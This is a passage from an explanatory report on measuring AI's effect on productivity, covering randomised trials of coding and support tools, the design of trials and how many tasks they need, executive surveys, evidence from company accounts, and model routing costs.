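AI tools for reviewing code raise the same problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people, 82% of whom had used AI for review. Using it more was not associated with less difficulty in reviewing. Interviews suggested that engineers turned to AI because they had too many pull requests to read, so the tools might still help. A company comparing its teams could therefore find the longest review queues where people used AI review most, even if the tool was shortening those queues.

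Chen and Stratton avoid much of this bias because they compare firms by when they adopted AI and count the work of all engineers, including those who don't use it. A company can do something similar by giving AI to some teams a few months before others, provided it doesn't start with the keenest or busiest teams.

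## Experiments that compare work with and without AI

Choosing at random who gets AI, as in a randomised trial, is the simplest way for a company to avoid giving it to its keenest or busiest teams first. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review that covers trials with programmers and doctors, explains that randomisation lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the AI rather than to earlier differences between the groups.

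Suppose 20 people in a support team of 100 work 50% faster than everyone else, and AI makes no difference to anyone. If the company gives AI to 50 volunteers and 15 of the fast workers volunteer, the AI users will resolve about 10% more queries than the others. If the company instead assigns each person by coin toss, about ten fast workers will land in each group, and the false gain disappears on average. Chance can still put twelve fast workers in one group and eight in the other, so researchers report a confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. If the interval includes zero, AI may have made no difference.

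*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) calls such trials "human uplift studies", where uplift means the change in what people achieve when they have AI. Randomisation doesn't fix a poor measure, so a trial that counts lines of code can show only AI's effect on lines of code. Trials also can't show the effect on people who refuse to take part, which has become a serious problem as more people rely on AI.

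### Two early results from programming

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave GitHub Copilot to a random group of developers before the rest. At the time, Copilot suggested code as the programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the three experiments, which covered 4,867 developers, and found a 26% increase in completed tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. The published version adds that the results varied across the experiments.

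Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. The companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works. Two of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, got the opposite result in early 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed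 it had shortened them by 20%.

The two results can both be right. Someone who has worked on the same code for five years may be able to make a change faster than they could explain it to an AI model and check the answer, which a new employee often can't do. The companies also counted finished tasks, which can rise because people work longer hours, while METR measured the time per task. Both trials tested tools that are now far out of date, so neither figure is a good forecast for a company buying coding agents today.

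Later research hasn't agreed on the size of the productivity gain. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomised. Half took place in laboratories and only three in companies, and their designs differed widely. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of coding agents, notes that laboratory experiments mostly find faster work with AI. Field experiments are split between those that find a significant rise in merged pull requests and those that find no significant change.

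### METR's second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. In it, 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

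| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A developer who takes 18% less time per task finishes 1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22 times as many tasks per hour, a gain of 22%. The gain for the new developers is about 4%. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so these data alone don't rule out that AI had no effect. METR thinks the true gain was larger because of the people and tasks missing from the trial.

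Some developers refused to join, and a growing share told METR (2026) that they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even if paid $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. Those who stay away for this reason expect the most from AI, and many of them are probably right. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so the lower rate may explain part of the reluctance.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined the study said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

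Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time on four of them. With AI, all ten take 80 hours instead of 100, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds two of those four from a trial, the trial will show a saving of 12.5% on the other eight tasks. If the developer withholds all four, it will show no saving.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the slowest of these tasks, the average time without AI will look shorter than it is, which again understates AI's benefit.

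Coding agents made time hard to record, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand, while an agent takes an hour but the developer spends only ten minutes of it giving instructions and checking the result. If the developer reports the full hour, AI will appear to increase the time by 50%. If the developer reports ten minutes, AI will appear to reduce it by 75%.

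Some developers said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. This could also bias the result in either direction, because a task with AI might take less time if the developer skipped the tests, or more time if the developer added them.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound. It also notes that the refusals and withheld tasks seem to involve a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the data as suggesting "material acceleration" from newer models. However, METR is confident that developers had become faster partly because of its conversations with them, and developers in the first trial had badly misjudged their own speed. The second trial makes it likely that AI was no longer slowing these developers down much, if at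 all, but it can't show whether the typical saving was 10% or 50%.

### Reported gains and measured gains

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, doctoral students and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

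Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed experienced developers down. Most of the respondents were different people doing different work, so they may have gained from tools that didn't help the developers in the trial. But METR's first trial is the only study METR knows of that collected survey and field-trial results for the same people on the same measure, and those results differed by 40 percentage points.

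There are other reasons to doubt the largest claims. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may be unusually enthusiastic. METR's researchers examined seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the questions about value. They could see the finished work in two of these cases, and were confident that both people had overstated their gains. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

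However, most respondents gave fairly consistent answers to different versions of the question. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats that as weak evidence, since nobody had to pay and the employer gets most of the value of a more productive employee.

Estimates based on logs have similar weaknesses. For a February note, a researcher at METR (2026) had a model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing those estimates by the time people actually spent gave time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. The researcher believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

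### Why time saved can overstate value

People use AI for some jobs they would never have attempted without it, which is one reason the speed and value figures differ.

METR (2026) illustrates the difference with the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, the engineer finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

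The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33% (8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33). The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. The increase in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents multiplied by pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

The range widens quickly as AI improves. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI.

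| What the calculation compares | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the old mix of work | +33% | +67% |
| Value of the work | +41% | +124% |
| Time for the new mix of work | +50% | +200% |

The order holds if people know which tasks AI speeds up and choose their work to get the most value from it. A firm's AI log covers only work that people chose to do with AI, so an estimate based on the log will usually be closest to the bottom row. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it take little effort.

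METR applies this reasoning to a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory, two researchers at Anthropic, that the company's chatbot, Claude, raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and estimated that it makes those tasks five times as fast, which gives a gain of roughly 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18. METR objects that the fivefold speedup comes from the particular requests people sent to Claude. Someone may translate a routine paragraph five times as fast without becoming five times as fast at the rest of their translation work.

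### Comparing newer AI with older AI

No one in METR's most recent trial had to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same script for fine-tuning (training a model further on new data) run faster.

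People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4). Counting active human time deals with the problem of agents that run in the background, and because the task was fixed, participants couldn't withhold tasks that suit AI. But this was a pilot with a single task that had a clear numerical goal, so the speedup could be very different on work with a vaguer aim. The result also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

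METR has also studied Anthropic's progress, though not with an experiment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other laboratories' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

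METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a before-and-after comparison, with no similar laboratory that lacked AI. METR ruled out one important alternative explanation, faster growth in computing power, but not all of them. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

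A July note by a METR researcher illustrates how much such estimates depend on assumptions. The note (METR, 2026) calculates how much more productive an eightfold rise in merged code would make a researcher who spends half the time coding. If each 1% increase in code raises the value of the work by a fixed percentage, however much code there already is, the researcher becomes √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive. If code and other work instead complement each other as strongly as Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI and human effort, and the other work stays the same, the gain is only about 26%. The note covers a range of assumptions because nobody knows which fits AI research.

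### Work outside programming

Customer support is a good place to measure output, because a resolved issue is a finished piece of work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer gave some of them an AI assistant before others. The assistant suggested replies during live chats. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

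Less experienced agents became both faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* notes that the early Copilot experiments also found the largest gains among less experienced workers. METR's first trial, which used very experienced developers, fits the same pattern. The support study relied mainly on the timing of the rollout rather than random assignment, so it is a difference-in-differences comparison.

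The output of office work is hard to count. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, ran a six-month randomized trial of access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, meetings and documents, with 7,137 workers at 66 companies. Of the workers given access, 80% used Copilot in the second half of the trial. During that period, these users spent two fewer hours on email each week and worked less outside normal hours.

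But the researchers could not detect any change in the number or mix of tasks people did. Some of the saved time apparently went to working less in the evenings, which benefits employees but doesn't raise the company's output. The study may also have missed some benefits, because its records came from Microsoft's own software, which can show how long someone spends on email but not whether they made a better decision afterwards. Giving AI to individuals may also do little for work that several people have to reorganise together.

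The British government's evaluations of the same product show how much the result depends on the method. In late 2024, the Government Digital Service gave Copilot to about 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is slightly more than two hours a week, close to the email saving in the randomised trial. But the savings were the civil servants' own estimates, and there was no control group.

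The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller evaluation over the same period, with 1,000 licences. It also observed people doing set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better, but they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less well, so counting only the time saved would overstate the benefit. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, although it had not made this a main aim and had collected little data on it.

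In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 American doctors to three groups. One group got Nabla and another got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, both of which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The third group worked as usual. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the third group, while those with DAX showed no significant change.

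Doctors in both groups used their tool in only about 30% of visits. If Nabla saved time only on the visits where they used it, the saving on those visits was about a third. The trial doesn't show whether the doctors saw more patients.

Time saved turned into output most clearly in customer support, where agents had a queue of similar queries and could each finish one alone. In software, it has done so only partly. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer and colleagues found AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%.

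### Designs a firm can use now

A company that has to introduce AI gradually can choose the order of teams at random. Suppose twelve teams are due to get a new coding agent. Four start in January, four in March and four in May. Until May, the company can compare the teams that have the agent with those still waiting. Every team eventually gets the agent, but the comparison ends when the last teams start, so it will miss gains that take a year to appear.

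If everyone already uses AI, a company can still test a change it is considering. It could give half of the teams a stronger model, or raise the spending cap for a random half of the employees who ask for more. The second trial would measure what the extra spending is worth, which can't be learned from a usage log.

There are more tasks than teams, so randomising tasks gives a more precise answer from the same number of people. For example, a support system can randomly show or hide AI suggestions for each incoming query. Because the queries come from customers, employees can't withhold the ones they would rather do with AI. Where employees choose their own tasks, the company should record each task before randomly assigning it to be done with or without AI, and follow up on any that nobody finishes.

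Randomising by task can miss effects on colleagues. If AI produces a long pull request, reviewing it may delay a colleague's task in the group without AI and make AI look better than it is. Randomising whole teams keeps most of this extra work in the group that caused it, provided teams review their own code.

The company should also choose its main measure before seeing any results. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures in research on coding assistants and productivity, and a typical study used about five. If AI had no effect and a company tested all 187 at the usual 5% significance level, about nine would look significant by chance.

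Random encouragement suits a company that can't or won't deny anyone access. Everyone may use AI, but a random half of employees also get something that makes them more likely to use it, such as a training session or a personal demonstration. Suppose 70% of the encouraged group then use AI and 40% of the others do, and the encouraged group produces 3% more. The 3% is an average over everyone in the group, although the encouragement changed the behaviour of only 30 people in every hundred. For those people:

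effect of using AI = difference in output ÷ difference in use = 3% ÷ 0.30 = 10%

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Chance decided who got the encouragement.
- The encouragement affects output only by getting people to use AI.
- It doesn't put anyone off AI who would otherwise have used it.
- One person's use of AI doesn't change the output of people in the other group.

The second assumption is the easiest to break. If the training session also taught people to organise their files, and that alone raised the whole group's output by 1%, AI accounts for only 2% and its effect is 2% ÷ 0.30, or about 7%. A session that takes up half a day of work makes the estimate too low, because the lost time reduces output.

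The company also has to measure use correctly. If many people in the group that wasn't encouraged use personal accounts that the company's logs miss, the true gap in use may be 20 points and the effect 15%. The result applies only to people who start using AI because of the encouragement. Enthusiasts who would have used it anyway may gain more, and people who still refuse might gain nothing.

### How many tasks a trial needs

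Small trials often fail because the time a task takes varies so much. One bug takes ten minutes and the next takes two days, and that variation can easily hide a 10% saving. A rule of thumb gives the number of tasks needed in each group:

n = 16 × (cv ÷ d)²

Here d is the smallest effect the company wants to detect, as a share of the average time. The coefficient of variation, cv, is the standard deviation of task times divided by their mean. If tasks take two hours on average with a standard deviation of two hours, cv is 1. To detect a 10% effect, the company needs 16 × (1 ÷ 0.1)² = 1,600 tasks per group, or 3,200 in total. Forty employees who each finish five tasks a week would need 16 weeks.

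The 16 comes from the usual standards for a trial, which are an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% significance level. To meet them, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With n tasks in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2 ÷ n) times the standard deviation. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × (cv ÷ d)², or about 16 × (cv ÷ d)².

Halving the saving to be detected quadruples the number of tasks needed, so detecting a 5% saving would take 6,400 tasks per group. Choosing similar tasks greatly reduces that number. If the coefficient of variation (cv) is 0.5, detecting a 10% saving takes only 400 tasks per group.

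Rearranged, the rule gives 4 × cv ÷ √n as the smallest effect that a trial of a given size can reliably detect. METR's first trial had about 123 tasks in each group. With a cv of 1, it could have reliably detected only effects of about 36% or more. METR reduced the noise by asking developers in advance how long each task would take and adjusting for their answers. If such forecasts explain half of the variance in task times, a trial needs half as many tasks.

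The rule assumes that each task is independent of the others, which isn't true when chance assigns people or teams and each of them does many tasks. A fast engineer's tasks all tend to be quick, so 20 of them carry less information than 20 tasks by different people. The number of tasks has to go up by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between the times of two tasks by the same person. With 20 tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and 1,600 tasks per group become 4,640. For whole teams, m is the number of tasks per team, which is usually much larger. Comparing each team with its own earlier record removes some of the lasting differences and brings the number back down.

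Encouragement designs need the most data because the trial has to detect the diluted effect, which is 3% instead of 10% in the example above. That takes about 17,800 tasks per group when cv is 1. A large support centre may handle that many queries in a week, but a legal department may not produce that many contracts in ten years.

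## What company accounts and executive surveys show

AI can save time on a task without changing what the company sells or spends. Researchers have looked for company-wide gains by surveying executives about AI's effects on their business and by comparing the accounts of firms that do and don't invest in AI. Most executives had seen no effect by the end of 2025. Some studies of company accounts find gains, but these are small compared with the ordinary differences between firms.

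### What executives report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69% of the firms used AI. But 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment.

The survey asked how AI had "affected the volume of sales per employee in your business". Executives could choose a gain or loss of more than 5%, a gain or loss of less than 5%, or no effect. To calculate an average, the researchers counted effects above 5% as 7.5%, those below 5% as 2.5% and no effect as zero.

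| | All | US | UK | Germany | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms using AI | 69% | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% |
| Effect on sales per employee, past three years | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% |
| Expected effect on sales per employee, next three years | +1.44% | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% |
| Expected effect on employment, next three years | −0.68% | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% |

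The average past gain depends heavily on what executives meant by "no effect". If the 89% who gave that answer had gained 0.5%, too little to notice, the true average would be about 0.74% instead of 0.29%.

The definition of "using AI" was also broad. A firm counted as a user if it had any of several technologies, including robots and driverless vehicles, and only 41% used language models to write text. Australia had the fewest users but the largest reported gain, so the share of firms using AI is a poor indicator of how much they benefit from it.

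The survey answers are now about a year old, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks. The Atlanta Fed (2026), which ran the American part of the survey, was already planning an update in May. A later British figure is higher but still small. *The Central Bank Measured Me And Found Me Underwhelming* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post, reports that firms in the Bank of England's November report put AI's contribution at about 0.5% over three years.

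Executives expected AI to have much larger effects over the next three years, though 60% still expected no effect on productivity. On average, they expected AI to raise output by about 0.8% and reduce employment by about 0.7%, so nearly half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. American workers who answered the same questions instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.45%.

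Yotzov and colleagues trust these forecasts partly because the same executives have predicted their firms' sales and staffing well in the past. But in one of the national panels, when one firm expected sales growth 10 percentage points higher than another's, its actual growth was only about 5 points higher on average. Executives also have far less practice at forecasting the effects of AI than at forecasting sales.

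### Perceived gains and gains in revenue

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives in the US, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), around the end of 2025. They asked separately how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment, and then calculated:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

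If a CFO says that AI raised revenue by 1% and cut employment by 0.5%, the implied productivity gain is about 1.5%. The average implied gain was 0.6% for 2025, and the CFOs' expectations for 2026 implied 1.8%. For 2026, they expected gains of more than 2% in finance and high-skill services, and smaller gains in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

The CFOs also estimated AI's effect on output per worker directly, and gave much higher figures. In the March version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues put the average at 1.8% for 2025 and 3.0% for 2026.

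The researchers think the gap probably reflects a delay, because better work takes time to bring in revenue. In all four sectors, the gain CFOs perceived in 2025 was close to the gain their revenue and employment forecasts implied for 2026. But the same CFOs made those forecasts, so the match shows only that they expect revenue to catch up. They may also be overestimating the gain, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, or their staff may be producing more work that customers don't pay for.

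Even the lower figure looks high compared with the other survey, in which American executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.24% over three years. That is less than half of what the CFOs' answers implied for 2025 alone. Part of the difference may come from how Baslandze and colleagues scored the answers. They counted the smallest increase a CFO could report, "1 to 5%", as 3%, and left out anyone who answered "not sure". If most of the firms whose CFOs were unsure had gained nothing, the average is too high.

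CFOs who said that developing or improving products was a very important reason for investing in AI reported implied gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than those who didn't. The difference was the same for reaching and serving customers. Cutting labour costs had no clear association with productivity, although it mattered somewhat more at large firms. A company that looks only for savings on staff could miss much of AI's benefit. This evidence is weak, though, because the same CFO rated the reasons and estimated the gains, and an enthusiastic one may give high answers to both.

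To see how much of the gain came from extra equipment and software, Baslandze and colleagues used a standard formula:

growth in revenue per employee = (α × growth in capital per employee) + everything else

Here α is the importance of capital in production, set at 0.3 for finance and high-skill services. If AI led such a firm to increase capital per employee by 1%, that would account for 0.3 percentage points of growth. Capital explained only about 15% of the average gain, because most firms rent AI through subscriptions, which their accounts record as running costs.

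The other 85% includes more than efficiency gains. If better marketing with AI lets a firm raise its prices by 2%, revenue per employee rises by 2% even though its employees produce no more than before.

### AI investment and company results

With company accounts, researchers don't have to rely on executives to judge AI's effect, but accounts rarely list AI, so researchers still need another way to find out which firms use it. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different data sources measure different things, such as inventing AI or using it, and can lead to different conclusions.

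Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured AI investment by the share of a firm's employees with AI skills. They found that this investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not in the previous decade. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, gives the figures for 2018 to 2024. Firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker, or about one point a year, and 7.5 points more growth in total factor productivity.

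Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to "organization capital", lasting knowledge of how to run the firm, which staff build into its systems and routines. According to Long, 58% of AI jobs help build it, compared with 31% of other jobs. The gains accumulate over several years, according to the University of Maryland's summary.

This is the best evidence so far that AI investment can show up in company accounts, but it concerns firms that hire AI specialists. A company that buys a chatbot for every employee but hires no specialists would appear to have invested nothing. Successful firms may also hire more specialists because they can afford to. According to Long, earlier productivity trends, acquisitions and industry shocks don't explain the result, which makes that explanation less likely. Good managers may still both hire AI staff and improve the business in other ways.

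In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI from 340,361 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. The model identified whether the company was using or investing in AI itself, excluding general remarks about AI's importance. Its classifications matched those of human readers 87% of the time in a check on 500 sentences. They then matched 1,296 firms that reported using AI in at least two consecutive quarters with similar firms in the same sector that didn't.

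| Yearly growth of AI adopters compared with similar firms | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points |

The gain of 1.6 points has a standard error of 0.87, so the true figure could plausibly be from slightly below zero to 3.3. In the period after ChatGPT's release, only the slowdown in employment is clearly distinguishable from chance. AI may have allowed these firms to hire fewer people, but a company that already plans to cut staff may also be keen to tell investors about AI.

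*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, by Colajanni (2026) for an association of chambers of commerce, also reports that AI adoption was positively associated with labour productivity from 2021 to 2025. The relationship was strongest for image recognition and process automation, so the finding is not mainly evidence about chatbots.

Payment records show what firms bought, without relying on managers' accounts. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) says that the companies spending the most on AI have more than doubled their revenue since ChatGPT came out, while those spending nothing grew by 15%. AI doesn't explain the whole difference, because fast-growing start-ups buy more of most things. Hiring also matters, since a firm that doubles both its revenue and its staff has no productivity gain. TechInformed reports that in a separate Ramp study of 21,559 US firms, heavy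 adopters increased their headcount by 10% in the two years after adoption.

The heavy AI adopters in Ramp's data added staff, while the listed companies Rice and Guerrini studied slowed their hiring. Firm size may explain some of the difference. In the CFO survey, small firms expected AI to increase their employment slightly, and large firms expected it to reduce theirs. Ramp's figure also describes growth over time, whereas Rice and Guerrini compared adopters with similar firms.

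Some savings wouldn't affect revenue per employee. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) compares firms' payments to AI providers with their payments to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, and Ramp says AI seems to be replacing a sizeable part of freelance spending. If a firm replaces $50,000 of freelance work with $2,000 of AI, it saves $48,000, but its revenue and headcount stay the same because freelancers are not employees.

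### Why one firm's accounts can't show a small effect

Suppose AI raises revenue per employee by 1.5%, and revenue per employee varies between similar firms with a standard deviation of 10% for other reasons. The sample-size rule for trials then gives:

16 × (10 ÷ 1.5)² ≈ 711 firms with AI, and another 711 without

A manager will learn almost nothing by comparing one firm that uses AI with one that doesn't. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the AI user will have the higher revenue per employee only about 54% of the time.

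Comparing the firm with its own past works no better. If its revenue per employee varies by 10% from year to year, by the same rule it would need 711 years of accounts before AI and 711 years after. One large customer can easily affect revenue per employee more than AI does. Even if the firm knew exactly what to expect in an average year without AI, the effect would have to be about 28% for the firm to have a good chance of detecting it in a single year's accounts.

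Large studies also have trouble detecting small effects. With 1,296 firms in each group and a standard deviation of 10%, Rice and Guerrini could, by the rule, reliably detect an effect as small as 1.1%, but their actual standard error raises that minimum to about 2.4%. Growth at listed firms probably varies by more than 10%, and some adopters started so early that they add nothing to the estimate for the years after ChatGPT.

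Executives can't see such a small effect in their accounts either, so their survey answers must come largely from impressions, what staff tell them, or the kind of time-saving estimates that vendors supply. When they report no effect, they may often mean only that they couldn't see one.

### Why gains on tasks may not reach the accounts

AI's true effect on most firms may be small. Economists disagree about how large it will become. Yotzov and colleagues cite one forecast that AI will raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and another that generative AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which would come to about 16% over the decade.

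A second possibility is that firms have AI but hardly use it. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists called its use "wide but shallow" in November. In the December 2025 part of the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, American employees used generative AI for an average of about 1.8 hours a week. If they got 75 minutes of work done in each of those hours, they would produce only 1.1% more in a 40-hour week. That gain would be too small to notice in most firms' accounts, even if AI works well whenever people use it.

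Firms may also need time to reorganise. Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the tasks AI doesn't help with may slow down until a firm adapts its processes to AI's output. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises.

Syverson (2026), who developed the idea with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, explains that accounting causes part of this pattern. When employees spend a year redesigning how a firm works, they create something of lasting value, but the accounts record only their pay, so output looks too low. Later, the firm benefits from the new design, but the accounts don't list it among the inputs, so productivity looks too high.

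Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. It moves five of them off their normal work for a year to redesign its processes around AI, and sales fall to $9.5 million, so revenue per employee falls 5%. The next year all 100 are back at their normal work, and the new processes lift sales to $10.8 million. Revenue per employee is now 8% higher than at the start, and almost 14% higher than in the redesign year. Part of that increase is the return on the five employees' redesign work.

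McElheran and co-authors (2025) report J-curve patterns in data on individual businesses. Rice and Guerrini think their results also fit a J-curve, since adopters did worse before ChatGPT's release and better afterwards. But the technology changed between the two periods, so adopters may have done better because generative AI was more useful than earlier technology, rather than because their earlier investments had begun to produce returns. The same doubt applies to Babina and colleagues' finding that only recent AI investment is associated with productivity growth.

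Brynjolfsson and Syverson, who helped develop the J-curve, disagree about how far along it the US is. In February, Brynjolfsson argued that the country was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it, citing productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025, The Decoder reports. Syverson is more cautious, noting that growth picked up in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small, and that sectors using more AI have improved only slightly more than others, a difference that could be due to chance.

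Syverson also says that the early phase of a J-curve can last more than ten years, so weak results today don't rule out large gains later. For the same reason, a manager could use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing investment.

Saved time may also go into checking AI's work or into breaks. In a June survey by the European Central Bank, about 56% of euro area workers who used AI said they completed more work, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026). Those who didn't complete more most often blamed the extra time spent on review.

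Customers may get the benefit instead of the firm. Suppose a firm's ten translators produce 1,000 documents a year, and it charges $500 for each. With AI they produce 1,200, but competitors also have AI, and the price falls to about $417. Revenue per employee doesn't change because revenue stays at $500,000, although each translator produces 20% more. Syverson points out that even monopolies usually cut prices when their costs fall.

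Finally, researchers may have misjudged which firms use AI and how much they spend on it. If 30% of the firms in a comparison group actually benefit from AI as much as the adopters do, a true effect of 1.5% will look like 1.05%, and a study will need about 1,450 firms per group instead of 711 to detect it. Rice and Guerrini found some sign of this problem. Across the whole period, adopters' employment growth was 1.4 points lower than that of similar firms, but 2.7 points lower when they counted only the clearest statements about AI. The gap may also be larger because firms that make clear statements use AI more.

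Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The true effect is small | Randomly chosen teams use AI heavily and still finish little extra work of the same quality |
| Firms hardly use AI | Gains grow when a company randomly encourages some teams to use AI for more of their work |
| Firms are still reorganising | Firms that adopted the same tools at the same time do worse at first and better several years later |
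| Saved time is lost | Tasks take less time, but finished work, staffing and costs stay the same |
| Customers get the gain | Each employee produces more, while prices fall and revenue per employee stays flat |
| Records of AI use are wrong | Estimated gains grow when researchers replace survey answers with payment and usage records |

A company can check its own records for lost time and falling prices, provided it counts finished work separately from revenue. Testing for a J-curve requires years of data from many firms, including those whose AI projects failed.

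## How software chooses a model for each task

A company that can't yet tell whether AI has made it more productive can still try to pay less for the work AI does. One way is model routing, in which software called a router chooses a model for each request or task. *How Smart Model Routing Can Cut LLM Costs by 10X* (ByteByteGo, 2026) contrasts two requests that many companies would send to the same model. The first is to label a support ticket as billing, technical or account-related, and the second is to explain why two sets of financial records don't match. A small model can usually label the ticket as well as a large one, for much less money.

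In ByteByteGo's example, the strongest model costs 1 cent per request, a medium one 0.2 cents and a small one 0.05 cents. Sending a million requests to the strongest model costs $10,000. If the small model can handle 85% of them and the medium one 10%, leaving 5% for the strongest, the bill falls to $425 + $200 + $500 = $1,125.

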